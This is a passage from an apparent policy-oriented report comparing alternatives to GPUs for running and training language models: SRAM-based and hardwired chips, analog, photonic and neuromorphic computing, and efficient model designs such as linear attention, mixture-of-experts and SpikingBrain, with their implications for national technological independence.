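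Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, could be stacked in a similar way. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of fast flash could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and be read at the same speed. Frequent writing wears flash out, so it could store a finished model's weights, which don't change, but the system would still need some ordinary memory for the cache, which changes with every token.

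### Very large on-chip memory

The American company Groq designs chips that use no external memory. A model's weights are stored in SRAM, spread across as many chips as it takes to hold them. The compiler, the software that translates the model for the hardware, schedules in advance what every part of every chip will do in each clock cycle. The chips therefore don't need the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict what comes next.

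Nvidia obtained Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip in the current version has about 500 megabytes of SRAM, and a rack of 256 chips has 128 GB with a combined bandwidth of 40,000 terabytes a second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the Nvidia system at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model with 31 billion weights, with a 100,000-token input. The next-fastest public service reached 870. But the Nvidia system was handling one request at a time on a private connection, while the public services were handling many customers at once, so the real advantage is probably smaller than fourfold. Nvidia also showed 10,996 tokens a second on stage, a figure it described as self-reported.

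Both numbers are far below the memory ceiling. If the whole rack could read at its full 40,000 terabytes a second, its memory would allow more than a million tokens a second at 31 GB per token. Memory bandwidth is evidently no longer the limit, so adding more would do little. The chips have to pass results to one another many times for each token, and those delays add up even though each hop takes only 350 nanoseconds.

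Groq's design gives up memory capacity. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, as much as 576 Groq chips, and it takes about 62 Groq chips just to hold Gemma's weights at one byte each. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia presented no results for models with a trillion weights, where capacity becomes the main constraint. GPUs can also share a model. Memory would limit eight Rubins running a 32-billion-weight model to about 4,000 tokens a second, although they too would lose time to communication.

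Cerebras, another American company, reduces that communication by making one chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Data can then cross the wafer without passing through slower external links. Cerebras designs the chip to route around the defects that any wafer contains. Its third-generation wafer, from 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM. On Llama 3.1 8B, Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 tokens a second from Cerebras and 609 from Groq's older hardware, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Nvidia's own figure for its H200 GPU was about 230. That fits the memory rule, since the H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and so could reach at most 300 tokens a second with 16-bit weights.

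A Cerebras wafer gives off 15 kilowatts of heat, more than the combined power budget of 300 Europa chips, and needs cooling to match. Ma and Patterson judge SRAM alone insufficient, because language models outgrew it and both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external DRAM. Even so, Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now serves some of OpenAI's inference.

### One model fixed in the circuit

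Taalas, a company in Toronto, goes further by building the weights into the chip. The wiring pattern permanently stores each weight next to the circuits that use it, so the chip never has to fetch weights from a separate memory. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*, Taalas changes only two metal layers out of roughly 100 for each new model. The company says it can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months.

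Taalas's first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user, over 70 times Nvidia's figure for the H200. Journalists at heise online got almost 16,000 from the public chatbot, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. CNX Software took its figures from the chatbot's own counter, but anyone who tries the demo can see that the speed is real. The claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power come only from Taalas.

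However, to fit the model onto one chip, Taalas compressed its weights to three and six bits, which made its answers worse. Bajic admits some loss of quality, and a contractor for the company writes in The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that the compression clearly harms the model. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next chip, HC2.

The other drawback is that HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which was already an old model when the chip appeared. Operators can change the length of text it handles and add small sets of extra weights to adjust its behaviour, but a new model needs a new chip. Because the weights are fixed, they are hard to tamper with and equally hard to correct. A state could keep a stock of such chips as a fallback, but to replace the ageing model it would need a foundry such as TSMC, which made HC1.

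AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. AMD (2026) says it will combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, but LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported in November that nobody outside the company yet knew how. Within nine months, the two largest GPU designers had each moved to absorb one of the most unusual alternatives to the GPU. These moves are good evidence that the ideas work, but they leave other countries with fewer independent suppliers.

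### Speed against capacity

These designs look very different when the model is large. The table shows how many chips each design would need just to hold the weights of two models, one with 32 billion weights and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. For chips with ordinary memory, the count assumes one byte per weight.

| Chip | Room for weights | Chips for 32 billion weights | Chips for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
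| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 1 | 10 |
| Axelera Europa | up to 64 GB | 1 | 44 |
| Cerebras wafer (2024), without external memory | 44 GB | 1 | 64 |
| Groq design, now Nvidia's | 0.5 GB | 64 | 5,600 |
| Taalas HC2 (planned) | about 20 billion weights | 2 | 140 |

The Europa figure is based on memory alone, since Axelera doesn't support models anywhere near that size. The HC2 figure is based on the target in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*. Each of the 140 chips would need its own wiring pattern because each would hold a different part of the model. Taalas said it would deploy a frontier model on HC2 this winter. If it succeeds, that will be a much better test of fixed weights than Llama 3.1 8B.

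The strongest broad result so far comes from a less exotic chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom purely for running language models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, tested it at OpenAI's invitation on several leading open-weight models, and it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been able to test. They had expected a first-generation chip to be uncompetitive, and were surprised that OpenAI had built a good all-round inference chip instead of specialising in one part of the job. The chip's design team went from its first hires to a factory-ready design in about 16 months. A newcomer can therefore catch up with Nvidia in inference, at least if it has OpenAI's money, engineers and knowledge of its own models.

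### Which chips have trained frontier models

None of this carries over easily to training. A training chip has to change the weights constantly, store the results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and exchange updates with thousands of other chips. Training also processes large batches of text at once, as in prefill, so it makes good use of all of a GPU's arithmetic units. A chip with fixed weights can't train a model. Europa, Jalapeño and Nvidia's Groq racks are also inference products, and *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip* (Vels, 2026) describes Axelera as one of several European start-ups that focus on running models and leave training to others.

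Google's TPU is the clearest exception. Peake reports that Google trains Gemini, its family of frontier models, on TPUs. The chip is built around a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so it can use a number many times after reading it from memory once. The first TPU could run models but not train them. It had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times its energy efficiency. In later generations, Google added training, HBM and fast links between chips. TPUs therefore depend on HBM, as GPUs do, and run into the same bandwidth limit in decode.

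Amazon's Trainium, which also uses a systolic array, is the most likely second case. Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner in 2024 and, according to Peake, runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, though that figure doesn't show how much of the work is training. It is also unclear how much training Anthropic's agreement to use up to a million TPUs covers, because Peake mentions only serving models.

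A frontier developer can do without GPUs, but the proven alternatives belong to two American hyperscalers. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015, so it could improve them on its own workloads for years before it had to win outside customers. A European or British start-up has no such captive demand. Unless a government or a large cloud company commits to buying its chips before they are competitive, it will find inference a much easier market to enter.

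## Can chips that compute with analog signals, light or spikes do the job?

The chips that have challenged the GPU so far are all digital, meaning they store numbers as ones and zeros and multiply them with logic circuits. Several research groups and start-ups want to multiply numbers using the physical behavior of electric currents or beams of light instead. This could in principle use far less energy, and some of these chips don't need the most advanced factories. But so far they have run only small language models, and usually only part of each, with ordinary digital hardware doing the rest. None can yet replace a GPU for a frontier model. Light is much closer to wide use for carrying data between ordinary chips than for arithmetic.

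### Multiplying with electric currents

Analog in-memory computing relies on two rules from school physics. Ohm's law says that the current through a device equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which measures how easily current flows. Kirchhoff's current law says that currents add up where wires meet. The chip has a grid of memory cells, one wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. The operator first programs each cell's conductance in proportion to one weight of the model. To multiply, the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. Each cell then passes a current equal to its conductance times its row's voltage, and each column wire collects the total:

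I = Σ G·V

Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and the voltages on their rows are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The cells pass 2 and 3 microamps, so the column carries 5 microamps. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million of these multiplications at once without moving the weights.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert every input into a voltage and every column current back into a number. The IBM-led study *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources of error. The cells never reach exactly the intended conductance. Their conductance also fluctuates from one reading to the next, changes with temperature and, in some types of memory, drifts downwards over time. Engineers can build more precise analog circuits, but the power and area these need grow exponentially with precision.

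The grid also suits only weights that stay fixed. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the text, so designers usually run it on digital circuits. Büchel and colleagues also consider analog hardware rather unsuitable for training, which keeps changing the weights.

### What noise does to a language model

To find out how much the errors reduce accuracy, Büchel and colleagues added noise measured on a real 64-core analog chip to the weights of two small models in simulation. The larger, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion weights. Its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 62.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, its score fell from 79.9% to 58.5%.

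They then trained the models to tolerate noise. Each model generated training text, and a copy learned to imitate the original's predictions on 20 billion tokens of it. During this training, the researchers added random errors to the copy's weights and clipped the largest weights. With the same chip noise, the adapted Phi-3-mini scored 66.2% on average and 71.4% on GSM8K, about as well as a digital model with its weights compressed to four bits. This is encouraging, but four-bit compression already makes models much cheaper to run on digital chips, so analog chips have to beat digital chips running four-bit models.

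Noise can also change how safely a model behaves. The unadapted Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts without noise and an average of 73% with it, though the rate varied a lot between runs. The adapted version still refused 81%. The smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no such drop. Developers would at least have to repeat their safety tests on the analog version of a model. Noise also makes it harder to verify what a chip has computed.

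The adaptation took about 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia GPUs, which is a lot for such a small model. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It leaves the original weights fixed in the analog grid and trains only a small set of additional weights to compensate for the errors. This improved results under noise for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights.

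The largest test on physical analog chips, reported in *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), used a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips multiplied by the fixed weights, and digital hardware did everything else. The GSM8K score of Llama 3 8B, a conventional model, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The score of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model of the same size, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%.

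A conventional model writes from left to right and can't revise earlier tokens, so one wrong token caused by noise can lead to errors in the rest of the answer. A diffusion model starts with blanks, fills in those it is most confident about, and leaves the rest until it has more context. To test this explanation, the researchers forced a very small diffusion model to settle on certain tokens either immediately or eight rounds later. Waiting cut the rate of later mismatches from 84% to 27%. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that errors average out over many rounds, because drawing fresh noise in every round brought no consistent benefit.

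More rounds make the model more accurate but slower. When Feng and colleagues increased LLaDA's rounds from 64 to 512, its accuracy on the chips rose from 22.7% to 71.2%, close to its digital score of 74.1%. But each answer took 5.58 seconds instead of 0.73 and used 3.15 joules instead of 0.41. Without a GPU's figure for the same task, it is hard to tell whether this saves any energy. The noise is still too high for ordinary models. By the researchers' provisional standard of a 2% loss, Llama could tolerate only a fifth of the noise in the test, and LLaDA about three-fifths at 256 rounds.

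### Multiplying with light

A photonic chip guides laser light through narrow channels. In the simplest design, one component dims a beam so that its brightness represents an input, and a second lets through a fraction that represents a weight. If the input is 0.5 and the weight is 0.4, the beam comes out with a brightness of 0.2, the product of the two. A detector then adds the products by collecting several beams and producing a current proportional to their total brightness. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a processor that sums brightness in this way and fits in a standard server rack. It has nine inputs and three outputs, so it can apply 27 weights at a time. It would need about 3.7 million passes to process one matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights.

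Brightness can't be negative, but weights often are. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, get around this with interference. Their chip sends light down two branches, one set by the sum of two numbers and the other by their difference. The detectors measure brightnesses that depend on the squares, and the circuit subtracts one from the other:

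(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

This chip can handle attention because its results have the right sign and both of the numbers it multiplies can change at every step. It computed the attention products of a model with 25.8 million weights, and digital processors did the rest. The model's text stayed on topic but had grammatical errors and invented facts, as expected from such a small model. The chip's precision was only about five bits.

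This prototype is also very slow, at 12,500 steps a second, because it adjusts the light by heating parts of the chip. The researchers project that a fast version could do 9.5 trillion operations a second per watt with fixed weights and 4.6 trillion when both sets of numbers change. For comparison, Axelera's digital Europa, already on sale, offers about 14 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt of its power budget. The converters and amplifiers around the light use most of the power, rather than the light itself.

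The American company Lightmatter described the best-known photonic processor in *Nature* in April 2025. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It ran several neural networks without retraining, including BERT, a Google language model from 2018, at close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that it also ran NanoGPT, a tiny text generator trained on Shakespeare.

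To get this precision from analog hardware, the processor gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplifies the result before converting it, so that the converter can detect small differences. It also has to stabilise each optical component separately, because they are all sensitive to temperature. The company gives the number of these components as at least 200,000 on one page and about a million on another.

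This is a serious engineering achievement, but it doesn't save energy yet. The processor does about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, while an H100 at its peak does about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits. Its speed also suggests that the electronics are holding it back. Physics World reports that it has four cores, each handling a grid of 128 by 128 weights, so its total speed implies that each core multiplies by its whole grid once every two nanoseconds. Lightmatter says one such multiplication takes 0.2 nanoseconds. The rest of the time is presumably spent getting numbers in and out.

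Light is also hard to store, so most photonic chips have no memory of earlier steps. *Photonic sequential logic circuits for stateful intelligence* (2026) describes circuits that add this memory. In a drone test, the circuits avoided obstacles in 97.7% of runs, about 57 percentage points more than a photonic system without memory. They also ran a simple generative language model.

The German company Q.ANT is closest to selling a photonic processor for this kind of work. In November 2026 it ran a large language model on a photonic chip paired with an AMD GPU, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. In place of an attention layer, the photonic chip ran a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves and can be done by light in a single pass. The announcement doesn't give the model's size, accuracy or energy use, so we can't judge how good the result was. Q.ANT plans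 to sell complete systems in the second half of 2027.

### How much can cheaper arithmetic save?

Even a perfect optical multiplier would save less than its inventors' figures suggest, because a computer does more than multiply. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the energy goes on one task, and that task becomes s times cheaper, the whole system improves by a factor of

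1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose 80% of a system's energy goes to matrix arithmetic, and a new chip does that arithmetic with a hundredth of the energy. The arithmetic now uses 0.8% of the original energy and the other tasks still use 20%, so the total is 20.8%. That makes the whole system about 4.8 times as efficient, not 100 times. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the gain would be only fivefold. If the new chip's converters added 10% of the original energy to the 20.8%, the total would be 30.8% and the gain about 3.2 times.

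For photonic chips, 80% is probably too high. Lightmatter itself says that memory and data movement take at least as much of the energy and time in AI work as the computation does. If arithmetic uses half the energy, an optical multiplier can at most halve the total. Analog in-memory chips also avoid the energy used to move weights, because the weights stay in place, while a photonic chip that fetches its weights from ordinary memory saves energy only on the arithmetic.

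Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication. A grid of 100 by 100 needs 200 conversions for 10,000 multiplications, or one for every 50, while a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 needs one for every 500. Similarly, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a modelling study in which optical hardware saved energy mainly with large models and large batches of users. This makes the hardware less useful as a hedge, because hyperscalers have the largest models and the most users. A ministry running a mid-sized model for a few thousand civil servants would gain less.

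### Light between chips

Light may be more useful for links than for arithmetic, because moving data uses so much energy. Optical fibre already carries data over long distances, and engineers are now bringing it closer to the processor. An optical link only has to deliver ones and zeros that the receiver can tell apart, so it avoids most of the precision problems of photonic computing.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists Lightmatter's optical link, Passage, as an early product and the photonic processors as research. Lightmatter likewise presents its processor as a possible future technology and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Google already uses optical switches with 136 ports each, which steer light between fibres with mirrors. Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, compares them with a laboratory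 prototype from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum. The prototype has only eight inputs and eight outputs, but loses less light than rival designs.

News stories often confuse using light to connect chips with using light to compute. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system from Peking University that links standard electronic chips with light. The electronic chips still do the computing, so the system speeds up the connection between them but doesn't replace the GPU.

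Better optical links improve large GPU clusters, so they help the hyperscalers at least as much as anyone else. A country that leads in them would still depend on Nvidia or another supplier for its accelerators.

### Spikes and random fluctuations

Neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy by skipping work. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total in its own small memory. When it receives a spike from another neuron, it adds that connection's weight to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets. A neuron does almost no work when it receives no spikes, so the chip uses little energy as long as most neurons are quiet. Ordinary language models use most of their weights for every token, so they don't skip work in this way.

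Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, started from an unusual model with 370 million weights. Every weight in its large matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor, so Loihi 2 can add and subtract instead of multiplying, and it can skip the 35% of weights that are zero. Instead of using attention, the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so analog noise and drift don't affect it.

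The researchers ran one block of the model on one chip and estimated from preliminary measurements that the whole model would run at 41.5 tokens a second and use 405 millijoules per token. Qwen2.5 500M, a small conventional model, reached at most 15.4 tokens a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small board for robots and other devices, and used at least 785 millijoules per token.

This is a real advantage in energy, but the model on Loihi 2 performs worse than Qwen. It averaged about 40% on six tests where guessing would get about 33%, while Qwen averaged 51%. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training would close much of the gap. They also estimate that Loihi 2 uses less than a fourteenth as much energy per token as an H100 running the same model, but that H100 was serving a single user, without batching. In prefill, with a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the H100 needed a quarter as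 much energy per token as Loihi 2.

Thermodynamic computing is at an earlier stage. Many scientific and AI methods need random samples, and a digital chip has to generate the randomness artificially. A thermodynamic chip would use the natural fluctuations in its own circuits. Engineers would design the circuit so that its most likely states correspond to the most likely answers, let it fluctuate, and read off its state as a sample. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, the thesis behind an ARIA programme, Bramhavar (2023) saw room for large improvements in sampling, but noted that nobody had yet demonstrated hardware for matrix inversion, a related use of physics, and compared it with digital chips. By Amdahl's law, more efficient sampling would do little for today's language models, because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, so it would need a different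 kind of model to be worthwhile.

### The distance to frontier models

The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so the best yardstick is Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights.

| Demonstration | Weights in the model | What the unusual chip did | Kimi K3 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog flash cluster (Feng and colleagues) | 8 billion | Multiplications by fixed weights | 350 times |
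| Analog noise in simulation (Büchel and colleagues) | 3.8 billion | Nothing; the researchers simulated its noise | 740 times |
| Loihi 2 (Abreu and colleagues) | 370 million | One block; the rest is an estimate | 7,600 times |
| Photonic attention (Ning and colleagues) | 25.8 million | Attention products | 110,000 times |

Lightmatter's processor also belongs near the bottom of this range, since even the larger standard version of BERT has only 340 million weights.

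Analog chips have improved quickly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) noted in March that earlier analog studies had used language models with only 1 to 3 billion weights, and Feng and colleagues reached 8 billion by November. Growing another 350-fold will be harder. An analog grid needs at least one memory cell for each weight, and it has to hold the whole model, as the Groq and Taalas designs do, because reprogramming the cells is slow. Büchel and colleagues suggest stacking the cells in many layers, and cite a projection that this could make some large models up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than on GPUs. They add that noise-tolerant training had been tested on real analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights.

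An analog fallback could be useful without matching Kimi K3, since a model with 8 billion weights can summarise documents or transcribe forms. But ordinary digital chips, including cheap and fairly old ones, already run models of that size well, so a government that only needs such tasks done has little reason to wait for analog hardware.

### Older factories and sovereignty

Bramhavar hopes new kinds of hardware will reduce dependence on leading-edge chip manufacturing, and there is a sound physical reason to think they might. Digital chips improve largely because manufacturers fit more and smaller transistors onto them. An analog grid does a multiplication in a single memory cell, where a digital circuit needs hundreds of transistors, so the grid can do a lot of arithmetic without the smallest transistors. Photonic components are larger still, at micrometres to millimetres across according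 to Ning and colleagues, and the wavelength of light prevents them from shrinking much further. Neither kind of component needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and factories in Europe and China can already make chips without them.

China has the strongest reason to try, since it can't buy those machines. In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the start-up Lightelligence opened China's first laboratory dedicated to photonic computing. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the lab as a bet on getting around American export controls. Investors seem to like the idea. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April 2026.

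The experiments only partly support the argument. The flash chips that Feng and colleagues used were made on a 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, and did useful arithmetic for an 8-billion-weight model. But each is bonded to a digital control chip made on a more advanced 12-nanometre process, and other digital hardware ran the rest of the model. Lightmatter's processor contains 50 billion ordinary transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Q.ANT's demonstration needed an AMD GPU, and Büchel and colleagues needed Nvidia GPUs to prepare their models for analog hardware.

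A country cut off from advanced chips could therefore make the analog or optical part at home and still lack the digital part. Its best option might be to accept slower digital chips. Manufacturers can make 12-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though far fewer companies make them than make 28-nanometre chips. A system built entirely on these older processes would be much more independent than one with an imported GPU, but nobody has yet shown such a system running a large language model from start to finish.

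## Can different model designs or decentralised training reduce the need for large data centres?

New chips take years to arrive, but anyone can change a model's design or training method on hardware they already own. Some newer designs process very long texts many times faster than standard ones, and a loose group of contributors has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. These methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. But no one has yet used them to train a frontier model without a very large data centre, and most of them help the owners of those data centres just as much.

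### Why long texts cost so much

Most large language models are transformers, which use attention to relate each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of each earlier token to score how relevant that token is. Then it averages the values, giving high-scoring tokens more influence:

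output = Σ exp(q·k) v ÷ Σ exp(q·k)

Both sums run over the whole text so far, so processing ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Processing 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and processing 10,000 takes about 50 million. The model also has to keep every key and value in its cache, which grows with the text.

Linear attention drops the exponential. The model then no longer has to compare the new query with each old key separately. It can add up the products of keys and values as it goes, in a table S of fixed size, and multiply each query by that table once:

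S = S(previous) + kᵀv, output = qS

The table stays the same size however many tokens the model processes, so the work per token stays constant. State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba, keep a similar fixed-size summary, from which older material fades.

These designs lose exact recall. Each token adds its numbers to the earlier ones, and after thousands of tokens the model can't separate them cleanly. It might retain the gist of a contract but lose an account number on the third page. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, measured this loss on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced its attention in several ways, retrained each version on the same 5 billion tokens, and tested whether it could retrieve one item planted in a long text. One version used a sliding window, which is ordinary attention over only the last few thousand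 tokens.

| Attention | General knowledge (MMLU exam) | Retrieval from 4,000 tokens | Retrieval from 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.8% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens | 61.7% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Linear only | 39.9% | 36.2% | 39.4% |
| Half linear, half sliding window | 56.1% | 96.8% | 44.4% |

The sliding window finds the item in the longer text about half the time, presumably when the item falls inside the window. Linear attention does badly even on the shorter text. Its low exam score probably also reflects the short retraining, because its design differs most from the original. Mixing the two restores most of the general knowledge but not the long-range recall.

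Many designers therefore build hybrids that keep full attention in a few layers. Pan and colleagues cite industrial work in which hybrids matched ordinary transformers at retrieval after enough training. If one layer in four keeps full attention and the rest use linear attention, the cache for a long text shrinks to roughly a quarter of its usual size. On a cheap inference chip such as Axelera's Europa, this would make room for about 120 conversations alongside a 32-billion-weight model, up from about 30.

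Training gains much less from linear attention. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers do most pretraining on stretches of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, where ordinary attention isn't a severe burden. At those lengths, most of the work is multiplication by the weights, which linear attention doesn't reduce.

### Coarser weights and idle ones

Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits. A two-bit weight can take four values and a one-bit weight two. Abreu and colleagues ran a model on Intel's Loihi 2 with weights of −1, 0 and 1, which take about 1.6 bits each. Kimi K3 fills the memory of 35 H100s at one byte (eight bits) per weight, and would need nine at two bits or five at one bit. If memory limits a chip's speed, two-bit weights could also let it generate text up to four times as fast as one-byte weights.

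Rounding a finished model's weights this coarsely usually damages the model badly, so developers generally apply the rounding during training instead. Training still normally requires a precise copy of every weight, because each adjustment is far too small to register on a scale with two or four steps. Very coarse weights therefore help a country run a model much more than they help it train one.

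Mixture-of-experts designs save computation in training because each token passes through only a few of the model's experts. The open research project Marin, which began at Stanford University, offers unusually good evidence because it publishes its experiments as they happen. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active, should in theory have trained 6.7 times faster than the team's dense recipe, but the real gain on Google's TPUs was 3.6 times. Much of the difference probably comes from communication, since the system has to send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. Mixture-of-experts designs thus depend more on fast links between chips, which are a strength of large data centres.

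In August 2026, Stanford's Marin project began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. A dense model of that size would need about 23 times as much computation per token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run takes about three months on 792 GPUs in 11 Nvidia racks and uses roughly 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1/37 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American export rule of January 2025.

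Marin's 535 billion parameter model was trained on 792 GPUs, a number many governments could afford. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing to a gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. An efficient design made the run small enough for a donor to pay for, but the project still depended on Nvidia.

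### SpikingBrain

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried combining an alternative model design with alternative chips. In September 2025 they presented two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, trained on several hundred C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. This is probably the best public test of whether the two can work together on a language model of useful size.

The team reused the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, because the queries, keys and values of an ordinary transformer are also a good starting point for linear attention. The smaller model alternates linear-attention layers with sliding-window layers. For the larger one, the researchers copied blocks of the original into 16 experts plus one that is always active, then trained the model further so that the copies would diverge. This model uses about 12 billion of its weights per token and keeps full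 attention in four of its 28 layers.

Each conversion took about 150 billion tokens, with training sequences lengthened from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Pan and colleagues describe this as about 2% of the data that training from scratch would need. That is fair for the conversion alone, but Alibaba had already used 18 trillion tokens to train the original model. A country that copied the method would still need someone else to train and publish a good transformer first.

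The conversion made the models somewhat less capable. The table compares both models with the original on three of the five tests the researchers used for the pretrained models. The original's scores come from the comparison with the smaller model, and they differ by about a point in the separate comparison with the larger one.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B, the original |
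|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 71.6% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 70.9% | 73.3% | 72.8% |

The smaller model does about as well on MMLU as Llama 3.1 8B. The larger one beats Meta's older Llama 2 70B on MMLU but only roughly matches the model it came from, despite having ten times as many weights. Both are much worse than the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B at following precise instructions, scoring 43% and 50% on a test of that skill, compared with 73%.

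In return, the small model reads long texts very quickly. It began answering a million-token prompt in 1.05 seconds, while the original took 27.9. The widely quoted speed-up of more than 100 times is for 4 million tokens, where the team couldn't run the original and had to extrapolate its time. Both figures come from Nvidia H100s. On a single MetaX chip, reading 128,000 tokens and writing 128 took 12 seconds instead of 45, but with 32,000 tokens the time fell only from 6.4 seconds to 4.4. A compressed version with a billion weights also ran on an ordinary desktop processor, where it wrote 15 times faster than a comparable Llama model at 256,000 tokens.

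The MetaX chips performed respectably. Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 25.8% on a cluster of Nvidia A800s. In a separate speed test, a C550 processed text at 77% to 93% of the rate of an A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. These results are good evidence that a state can train mid-sized models without Nvidia. They don't show that it can do without the rest of the supply chain, because each C550 contains 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

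The model's use of spikes has contributed little so far. The model divides each intermediate result by a threshold and rounds it to a whole number of spikes. With a threshold of 0.2, a value of 1.0 becomes five spikes. A neuromorphic chip could then add weights when spikes arrive instead of multiplying. Pan and colleagues estimate that this would use 97.7% less energy than 16-bit arithmetic and 85% less than 8-bit arithmetic. However, they ran the models on conventional chips, and the estimate leaves out the circuits that would control the spikes. It also assumes that a chip can skip fetching individual unused weights, but real memory delivers weights in blocks.

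The successor, SpikingBrain2.0, appeared in April 2026. It has 5 billion weights and keeps more than 95% of the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Pan and colleagues converted the language model with only 14 billion tokens and about a week on 32 GPUs, which a university could afford. A simulated spiking circuit used 47% to 48% less power than an 8-bit equivalent, a much smaller saving than the earlier estimate. With a prompt of about 500,000 tokens, the model began its answer 4.5 times sooner than the original but wrote each later token only 1.12 times as fast. The new version improves the design, but it doesn't strengthen the case for MetaX because it was trained on Nvidia A100s.

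### Training at many sites

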